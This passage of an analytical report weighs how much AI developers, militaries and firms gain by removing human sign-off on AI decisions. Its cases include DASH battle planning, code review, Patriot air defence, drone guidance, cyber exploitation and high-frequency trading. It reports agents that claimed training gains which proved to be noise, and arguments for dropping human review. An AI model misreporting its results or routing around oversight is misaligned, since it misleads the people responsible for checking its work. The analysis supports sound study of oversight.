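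The arrangement also depends on recognising which decisions need a person's approval. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone find its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore separately measured discrimination, the chance that an agent is more confident on a task it gets right than on one it gets wrong. Recent models generally improved on this measure in customer service, but not noticeably on the general tasks, where some of the newest became worse. A company can still require approval by type of action, such as any payment above a certain sum, without relying on the agent's confidence. But selective sign-off fails if the dangerous decisions look routine, are too numerous for people to examine, or have to be made in seconds.

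### Questions that divide the views

Most of the disagreement is over six questions. The first five are about how large the advantage is, and the last is about whether it can become decisive. The answers may differ between a software company and an air-defence battery.

| Question | Full delegation gains more if | Restraint costs less if |
|---|---|---|
| How much time does sign-off cost? | People are the slowest step and delay is expensive | Computing, experiments or manufacturing take much longer than approval |
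| What do errors cost? | Errors are rare or cheap, or other people pay for them | Errors are expensive and reviewers catch many of them |
| Can rivals exploit the system? | Opponents cannot predict or mislead it | Opponents learn how to trick it and nobody notices |
| How do others react? | Customers and allies do not mind, or cannot tell | They take their business or cooperation elsewhere |
| How much of the gain does selective sign-off keep? | Dangerous decisions are frequent, urgent or hard to recognise | They are few, slow and easy to recognise |
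| Does a lead last? | Each gain speeds up the next faster than rivals can copy | Rivals catch up by copying or theft, or stop the leader by sabotage |

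## How much time human sign-off costs

A simple formula shows how much human sign-off slows a restrained rival as AI gets faster. Suppose a task would take a person *w* minutes and AI does it *s* times as fast, so the work takes *w*/*s* minutes. Both competitors also face a delay of *b* minutes that neither can remove, such as an experiment that has to run or a part that has to arrive. The restrained rival spends a further *h* minutes on each approval and requires one for a share *q* of its tasks. Its average task takes *w*/*s* + *b* + *qh* minutes, and the fully delegating competitor's takes *w*/*s* + *b*. The ratio of their speeds is

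*R* = (*w*/*s* + *b* + *qh*) / (*w*/*s* + *b*)

If *R* is 2, the delegating competitor finishes two tasks in the time its rival takes for one. The table applies the formula to a task that would take a person 100 minutes and an approval that takes 10.

| AI speed-up (*s*) | Shared delay (*b*) | Share of tasks needing approval (*q*) | Full delegation, minutes | Restrained rival, minutes | Ratio (*R*) |
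|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 110 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 31 | 41 | about 1.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If a task takes 100 minutes, a ten-minute human approval makes the rival take 1.1 times as long as the actor that skips approval. If the task takes one minute, the rival takes 11 times as long. That ratio falls to about 1.3 when both sides also face a 30-minute delay, and it would barely rise further even if the AI worked instantly. Without the shared delay, requiring approval for only one task in twenty cuts the ratio from 11 to 1.5. With both the shared delay and the occasional approvals, it is 1.02.

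The formula is a version of Amdahl's law. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer has limited value if part of a program can't be split between them. The restrained rival in the example needed 110 minutes before it had AI, and 10 of those were for approval, which AI can't shorten, so AI can make it at most 11 times as fast.

The same law limits the delegating competitor wherever *b* is large. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that in January 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, or 0.6 to 0.8 points after allowing for essential tasks that AI could not speed up. The estimate uses data from November 2025, and newer models can probably do some of those tasks, but a company gains nothing on them by abolishing approval.

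### Queues and parallel work

In practice requests queue, but the formula assumes that a reviewer is free whenever an agent asks. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average time from request to decision is *h*/(1 − *u*), a standard result from queueing theory, where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. If reviews average ten minutes, a decision takes 20 minutes on average when the reviewer is busy half the time, and 100 minutes when the reviewer is busy 90 per cent of the time. If requests arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, the queue grows indefinitely. Faster AI produces more requests, so the delay gets longer unless the company hires more reviewers or requires fewer approvals.

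Parallel work reduces the effect of approval delays, because other agents can work on different tasks while one waits for an answer. A company with a thousand unrelated bugs will fix each one later if it requires approval, but it can still fix as many in a month if its reviewers keep up. Delays do the most damage when each step depends on the one before, as in a line of research or a battle. The formula also leaves out the mistakes that reviewers catch.

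### Battle plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force measured the speed of AI planning in 2025 in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH-2, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that picks the best available weapon for each target. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), from the defence news site Breaking Defense, reports that people using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. The AI was therefore about 400 times as fast per plan. The Air Force had claimed only a sevenfold gain in DASH-1, a few months earlier.

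Some of the AI's plans in DASH-2 would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. He expected people to keep checking the plans and making the decision for the foreseeable future. In the Air Force's more favourable account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, Henley (2025) describes the software as about as accurate as people, and adds that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Both accounts may be right, because people's plans often fail too.

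Henley also reports that two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent a minute on each solution from one tool would need more than 100 hours to read them all. An army that keeps human approval would therefore need software to draw up a shortlist, and its officers would approve a choice that AI had already narrowed.

In DASH-3, American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce their plans. The AI systems needed less than a minute, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Forty-eight per cent of the human plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans.

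In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the colonel in charge explained several ways the comparison favoured the software. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the participants under stress. Most participants had trained only for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing for its software. Nobody counted that preparation as planning time. The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure covers all the human plans. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

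These figures compare a side that used AI with one that had none, so they don't measure the time that approval adds. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to compare the AI's ten plans from DASH-2 and choose one. The step then takes 128 seconds, compared with eight seconds for an army that lets the AI choose, so *R* is 16. The army that keeps approval is still more than seven times as fast as when people wrote the plans.

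Generating plans is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how staff produce an executable plan. If each step took 16 minutes, the whole process would take 208. Cutting plan generation to almost nothing would shorten the process by about 8 per cent, to 192 minutes. Two minutes of human approval would then add about one per cent.

If the Air Force developed AI for the other 12 steps too, approval would matter much more. With every step 400 times as fast, the work would take 31 seconds. A single two-minute approval at the end would make the restrained army take almost five times as long as its opponent, and an approval after each step would make it take 51 times as long. But if the aircraft then had to fly for an hour to reach their targets, the single approval would lengthen the operation by only about 3 per cent. In air defence and cyberattacks, there is often no comparable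 delay between the decision and its effect.

### Agents that wait for people

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that agents in its employees' sessions spend around 80 per cent of the time waiting for human input. If all that waiting disappeared and the work were just as good, a session would take a fifth of the time, and *R* would be 5.

The true delay from approval is probably much shorter. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* explains that agents also wait for instructions, decisions and feedback. If approvals accounted for a quarter of the waiting, abolishing them would shorten a 100-minute session to 80 minutes, and *R* would be 1.25. Employees also run several agents at once, so one agent's waiting time need not delay their overall work.

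A fast agent can spend most of its time waiting for people, even if they answer quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an Anthropic analysis of Claude Code users up to early 2026, in which the coding agent typically worked for about 45 seconds at a stretch. If a person takes three minutes to reply after each stretch, the agent waits 80 per cent of the time. Halving the agent's working time would raise that share to almost 90 per cent, even with the same reply time.

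People's attention is limited, too. By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Setting up and supervising AI accounted for 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce, according to an estimate in the October study reported by the business magazine Inc. Russia. An employee who read it all before approving it would have little time left to decide what the agents should do next.

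Users have responded by approving fewer actions. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Code generally took about 20 actions before it needed human input, twice as many as six months earlier. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work, against 5 per cent for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving actions to supervising them, which cuts *q* without removing people altogether.

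### Waiting that makes the work succeed

Some of the time that agents spend waiting for people improves the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on its researchers' use of agents for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that succeeded. They might have corrected the agent or given it missing information, and without that help it might have finished sooner and failed. The figure is approximate because OpenAI used another AI system to judge success and excluded uncertain cases.

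Anthropic's data from November 2025 also suggest that human correction helps AI complete longer tasks. When software sent tasks directly to its model Claude, the success rate fell to 50 per cent for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In the chat application, where users can correct Claude as they go, Anthropic estimated that the rate would not fall to 50 per cent until tasks reached about 19 hours. People may bring different tasks to the chat application, and today's models are more capable. Still, a company that stopped its staff from answering agents' questions would avoid the delay but lose this help. It would keep the help if it abolished only final approvals.

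Anthropic also measures how independently its agents work, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close human direction. It "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. By this measure, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. It led 26 per cent, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work it measured.

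The 26 per cent therefore describes supervised AI and, like the 80 per cent, it is a company's measurement of itself.

More agent activity doesn't necessarily speed up research. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August 2026, and 5.7 by November. OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will increasingly limit progress, so much of the agents' extra effort could go into tasks that weren't holding research back.

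Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, applies a similar argument to increases in code. If work other than coding took half of researchers' time and every piece of code still required that work, even instantaneous coding could only double their output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his model. At Anthropic, engineers' commits (recorded changes to code) increased fivefold in six months, according to Inc. Russia. On Kwa's assumptions, a fivefold increase is possible only if other work had taken at most a fifth of the engineers' time, or if they now write more code for each idea. In the second case, five times as much code would bring much less than five times as much progress.

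Staff surveys are also a poor guide. METR (2026) reviewed a survey on model use in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. In November, METR assessed Anthropic's research itself. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR found internal AI was probably helping the company improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, although the published assessment omits most of the decisive evidence. People were still making the main decisions, so this finding doesn't show how much an actor would gain by handing all decisions to AI.

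### Code review at one company

Software companies offer more detailed evidence because they record every change and every review. A developer proposes a change to a shared program by submitting a pull request, which colleagues traditionally review before it becomes part of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed.

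By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer had doubled.

The company coped mainly by having software review the code. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Human review also became more superficial. The share of pull requests that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

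People still reviewed more pull requests in total than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. Reviewers commented on about 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, an increase close to the growth in the number of reviewers. They approved roughly another 150 of the 310 without comment, and about 100 had no human review.

By a rough estimate from these numbers, the company could have handled 1.5 times as many pull requests as before if it had kept human review at its old level and each reviewer's workload the same. It actually handled 3.1 times as many, so relaxing human review roughly doubled its capacity. The estimate counts pull requests but ignores their value, and it assumes that the company could not have recruited more reviewers or given them better tools.

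He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to completion. The other pull requests also had to wait for review, so the total delay from sign-off is longer than this difference. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically, which probably reduced the difference.

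The company saw no sudden drop in quality. It did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and would not show whether the code was gradually becoming harder to maintain. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

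*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers disagree about whether to keep human review. Some see it as the bottleneck that stops companies from benefiting from AI. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that code "must not" be reviewed by humans. Others insist that people remain accountable at every step. The paper cites research in which the burden of review offset the extra output from AI, leaving developers no more productive. If that were typical, companies would have to cut back human review to get most of the gain from AI. The company that He and colleagues studied did better, even though people still reviewed two-thirds of its changes, often without writing any comments.

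## Contests decided in seconds: air defence, jammed drones, cyber attack and trading

Removing human approval should help most in contests where a person has little or no time to act. A slow code review delays a software company by hours or days, but in air defence the missile may land before anyone has approved the shot. Drones that lose their radio link, cyber attacks and high-speed trading can present the same problem. In all four areas, organisations already let software take some actions without approval but keep other decisions for people.

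| Contest | What software can do without approval | What people usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence | Choose targets and fire interceptors | When to switch on automatic mode, and whether to stop an engagement |
| Jammed drones | Steer the last stretch to the target | What to attack |
| Cyber attack and defence | Find flaws, exploit them or write repairs | Which tasks an agent may do alone, and whether to install a repair |
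| Trading | Place and cancel orders | Strategies and risk limits |

### Automatic air defence

The Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But intercepting a ballistic missile requires too many steps too quickly for a person to direct, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War.

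Automatic defence is now common. The American Phalanx gun has defended ships automatically for decades, according to *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, and several countries use surface-to-air weapons with autonomous controls. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits supervised systems of this kind for urgent defence, especially against saturation attacks, which use more missiles or drones than people can handle one by one.

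Suppose 20 missiles arrive over two minutes and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each interception. The officer can approve eight, and the other 12 missiles arrive unopposed. A battery in automatic mode could fire at all 20 if it had enough interceptors. But so could a battery whose officer approved firing at the whole salvo at once, so the disadvantage of requiring human approval depends heavily on how many interceptions each approval covers.

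Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq supports both sides of the argument. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The units did not engage several other Iraqi missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members.

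Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that two of 11 American Patriot engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one in 20,000. Friendly flights outnumbered the enemy missiles Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very low rate of misidentification could account for a large share of its engagements.

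People contributed to both mistakes. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the crew that shot down the Tornado acted on the computer's recommendation, believing the aircraft was a missile coming to destroy their outpost. Commanders then added a human check by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

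The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. It also blamed the poor performance of the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, and weak links between air-defence systems. Hawley doubts that people can supervise reliably at all when events move this fast. One general asked him how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army had taught crews to trust the system, and Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

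After the second loss, the US Air Force took over the authority to fire. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the change did not show how many interceptions are missed when crews must wait for approval. Automatic firing probably gives a very large advantage against a salvo of missiles and a much smaller one against aircraft, where there is more time to decide and more risk of hitting a friendly aircraft, but the 2003 record contains no direct measurement of this advantage.

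People also misidentify aircraft without automation. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed that Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter was suspected, though investigators had not confirmed it. If a fighter was responsible, pilots shot down more friendly aircraft in one morning than Patriot did in the whole 2003 campaign.

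### Drones that lose their radio link

Many of Ukraine's small attack drones fly by radio control, and jamming can cut the link shortly before impact. One remedy is to fit the drone with a module containing a camera and a chip. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explains that the module's software helps the operator recognise a target and lock on to it, then guides the drone there. The drone flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres by itself, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

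The best-known figures on the effect of autonomous guidance come from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. In her 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, she puts drones' success rate at 10 to 20 per cent without it and 70 to 80 per cent with it. At the midpoints, 75 out of 100 drones would hit their targets instead of 15.

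The figures are weaker evidence than their frequent repetition suggests, because Euromaidan Press and Breaking Defense (2025) both took them from Bondar. Only about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's drones had the guidance at the time, and the units that received it may have had better pilots or chosen easier targets. A fair test would have the same crews fly both kinds of drone against similar targets under similar jamming. Still, even a rise from 20 to 70 per cent would be a three-and-a-half-fold increase, large enough that a gain would remain even if the figures were considerably wrong.

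Some forecasts based on these figures were too high. Ukraine wanted half the drones it bought in 2025 to have the guidance, and Breaking Defense predicted "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". With the same number of drones, Bondar's figures imply roughly a threefold increase, because the half without guidance would still hit only about 15 per cent of the time. A twelve-fold increase would also require flying many more drones.

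Bondar's figures compare automatic steering with manual steering. They do not show what an army gains by letting software choose whom to attack. Her report describes human oversight as still critical in decisions to attack, and she told GZERO in 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet on the Ukrainian battlefield (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

How much an army loses by keeping human approval therefore depends on its rule. If a person must be able to stop the drone until impact, jamming will defeat many attacks and the success rate may stay near 10 to 20 per cent. If a person must choose the target but software may finish the attack, the success rate can reach 70 to 80 per cent. The army then gives up only the chance to call off the attack during the final approach, for instance because a civilian has walked into view. At 100 kilometres an hour,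 that approach takes about 4 to 36 seconds.

Ukraine also wants more autonomy to keep its drone operators alive. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade said it had lost up to 70 per cent of its operators in a single week to an elite Russian drone unit. The defence minister's near-term goal is for operators to fly drones from anywhere in the country, and his ultimate goal is full autonomy. Operators in a distant city can still approve every attack, so the army could get most of the protection without full delegation, as long as it can maintain a link to the drone for part of the flight.

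### From a software flaw to an attack

Cyber attackers try to use a software flaw before defenders fix it with a patch. Google's security researchers measure the average time from a patch's release to the first attack that uses the flaw. This average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that it fell to minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that attacks start, on average, before the patch is released.

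A separate industry tracker, the Zero Day Clock, measures the time from a flaw becoming public to an attack that uses it. An opinion article on machine-speed warfare in The Cipher Brief reports that this average time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's makers project one minute by 2028. The article argues that if an attacker's AI can exploit a flaw in minutes while a person must review every repair the defender makes, then in some situations the review "is the step that ensures we lose". It limits this argument to a narrow class of decisions and accepts that reviewers still catch errors in others.

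The figures support the argument less directly than they seem to. If an attack starts before a patch exists, there is nothing to approve, so the defender gains nothing by dropping human approval of patches. AI would help only if it could find and repair the flaw first, or detect the attack and block it. The average can also combine very different cases. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the average is minus seven days, but in the second case the defender has more than two weeks to install the patch, and an hour of human review would make little difference.

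Much of a cyber contest also runs far more slowly than the attack itself. SecurityWeek reports that intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before but down from 146 in 2015. If a company with that median delay takes another hour to approve a response, the approval adds about 0.3 per cent to the delay. Detecting intruders sooner would help the company much more than handing all decisions to AI.

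The delay caused by human approval matters more after a security alert. Google's researchers found cases in which one group of attackers passed its access to another in 22 seconds, far less time than an analyst would need to read the alert. Software could immediately disconnect a suspect machine from the network and leave a person to decide when to reconnect it. The defender would then be delegating an action that it can easily reverse, though the disconnection would interrupt some work.

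All work at US Army Cyber Command, which both defends and attacks networks, is "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" for now, according to its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Staff watch AI agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks the agents may later do unsupervised.

Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, which would make it about 90 times as fast. This is a commander's remark about one kind of work, not a published measurement, and it compares supervised AI with no AI. An opponent that works without human approval might be faster still, but no comparable figure exists for how many attacks a fully automated defence stops that a supervised one would miss.

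### Trading in millionths of a second

Trading is the closest thing to a measured case of full delegation. High-frequency trading firms let software place and cancel orders without anyone approving each one. Part of their income comes from latency arbitrage, which means exploiting price differences so obvious that only speed decides who profits. For example, when a share rises from £10.00 to £10.05 on one exchange, an offer to sell at £10.00 may remain on another for an instant. A firm gains about 5p a share if it accepts that offer before a rival does or the seller cancels.

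Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*. Because ordinary market data omit failed attempts and show only the winners of a race, the economists obtained all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the exchange concerning 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed.

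NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* found that such a race took place about once a minute for a typical company among the 100 largest. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race lasted 79 millionths. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, long enough for some 2,500 average races to finish one after another. A firm that required human approval for each order would win practically none of them, so full delegation gives a decisive advantage in this kind of trading.

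The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the trade was losing money one second later. But races made up 22 per cent of trading in the 100 largest companies. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about £60 million a year was at stake in the United Kingdom and about $5 billion in stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading in London and leaves out futures, currencies and bonds. To compete, firms must also pay for microwave links, specialised hardware and sites beside the exchanges.

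Three firms won about 55 per cent of the races, and six won 82 per cent. The same six also lost in 87 per cent of the races, because they entered so many and often raced one another. They needed automation to compete, but it did not determine which of them won. Even if every firm had identical technology and saw the news at the same instant, the exchange would process one firm's order first, and that firm would collect the money.

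People still write the trading programs and choose the strategies, and the exchange's computers run risk checks on each order before it can trade. People also set the trading rules, and different rules could remove the reward for tiny speed advantages. For example, an exchange could hold frequent batch auctions, in which it collects orders for a short interval and then processes them together, so that arriving a few millionths of a second earlier brings no benefit. A person would still be too slow to approve every order.

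### Preset limits and imitation

In all four contests, people approve a type of action in advance instead of approving each action. A crew switches on automatic mode, an operator locks a drone on to a target, a board clears an agent for a task, and a trading firm sets its risk limits. None of this is full delegation, since people still decide what the software is for and when it may run. A rival that keeps human approval can do the same and keep most of the speed, if its rules let one approval cover many actions.

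Limits set in advance work only as well as people foresee the situation. Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq in 2003 had few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. A trading program receives prices and orders in a fixed format, and its owner learns within seconds whether a trade made money. That is probably one reason delegation has gone further in trading than in war, although programs can also fail very quickly when nobody stops them.

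An edge over a slow opponent also disappears once the opponent automates. Russia and Ukraine were both adding machine learning to their drones by mid-2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, describes how jamming led both sides to use drones that trail fibre-optic cables, and how AI guidance became the next step when work began on countering those. Trench Art reports that Ukraine put the guidance on short-range drones at scale in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026. Each step helps the side that takes it first, but the main result is that the last side to automate loses.

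### Whether a narrow win spreads

A large advantage in one task can bring a small gain in the wider contest. With automatic guidance, the 100 drones score 75 hits instead of 15. But if the army's scouts find only 40 worthwhile targets in that time, the guided drones can destroy only 40, and the gain is 25 targets instead of 60. The army also saves drones, which is valuable, but the number of targets it can find now limits how many it can destroy.

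Similarly, Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran but led to no strategic success. The AI in that case assisted people, so a fully delegated force might do better, but removing human approval would not by itself fix a poor choice of aims.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the new technologies in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural change in how wars are fought. Ukrainian officials say drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. If drones do most of the destruction, a lasting edge in guiding them could affect the whole war. However, both sides can adopt these technologies, and people still piloted most of the drones behind that figure.

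The fastest trading firms beat every slower rival in the race to trade at an out-of-date price, but their advantage doesn't spread to the rest of investing. An investor who trades £1 million loses about £50 to these races on average. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. That matters to large funds, but slow investors stay in the market and choose their shares on grounds that don't depend on speed.

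Air defence is the most likely exception, because an army that fails there once can lose far more than that engagement. If 12 missiles get through while an officer is still approving fire at the first eight, they may destroy the airfield or headquarters on which the campaign depends. An army that keeps human approval could avoid this by authorising automatic fire against missiles in advance, while still requiring a person's decision to shoot at aircraft. This works only if its radars can distinguish missiles from aircraft, which Patriot's radars twice failed to do in 2003.

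## How errors build up when nobody checks

An actor that removes human approval saves time but also lets through the mistakes approvers would have stopped. Many of these mistakes do little harm, but others grow because each step of a task builds on the one before, many copies of a model make the same mistake at once, or a system runs in conditions nobody built it for.

### Errors along a chain of steps

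Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 steps, this is about 37 per cent.

The calculation is too pessimistic when an agent can correct itself, as it often can in programming, where a faulty program crashes or fails a test. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step, and *d* the share of errors that the agent both detects and repairs before they do harm. The chance of success is then

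(1 − *e*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

| Share of errors repaired (*d*) | Chance of completing 100 steps if *e* is 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 37 per cent |
| Half | 61 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 99 per cent |

An agent that repairs nine errors in ten can therefore finish most long tasks without human help. But it can repair only the errors it notices. A failed test shows up within seconds, while a wrong assumption about customers may stay hidden until the product is on sale.

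Checks along the way can save time. An agent that discovers only at the end that it has failed must start again, and at a 37 per cent success rate it needs about 273 steps on average to produce one good result. If somebody checks the work every ten steps, catches every error and sends back only the faulty stretch, the agent needs about 111. The approvals then make the task faster if together they take less time than the 160 or so steps they save. An automated test would save the same steps without a person, but many kinds of work have none.

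### Success half the time and four times in five

To measure how well AI agents handle longer tasks, METR estimates how long each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, would take a skilled person, then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to that time. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate, and its 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon at almost 12 hours, but its analysis implies an 80 per cent horizon of little more than one hour.

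An actor that intends to check nothing needs to know how long a task can be while still being nearly certain to succeed. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of the gap in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, its 80 per cent horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50 per cent horizon. The same formula gives a 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth as long as the 50 per cent horizon. For Opus 4.6, the model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of nearly four hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about ten minutes.

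The measured 80 per cent horizon is much shorter than that, partly because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve METR uses. When METR's analyst counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50 per cent horizon fell to nine hours and the 80 per cent horizon rose to more than two hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also finds that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a slight change in reliability in that range can move a horizon a long way.

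Agents succeed less often in real research than in these tests. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear requests and faulty tools.

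A failed task may do little harm if someone notices the failure, but it is more dangerous when the agent reports success and others build on the result. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers compete. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but careful verification showed that the gains were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. A laboratory that had accepted the older models' results unchecked would have based its next experiments on improvements that did not exist.

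### Copies that fail together

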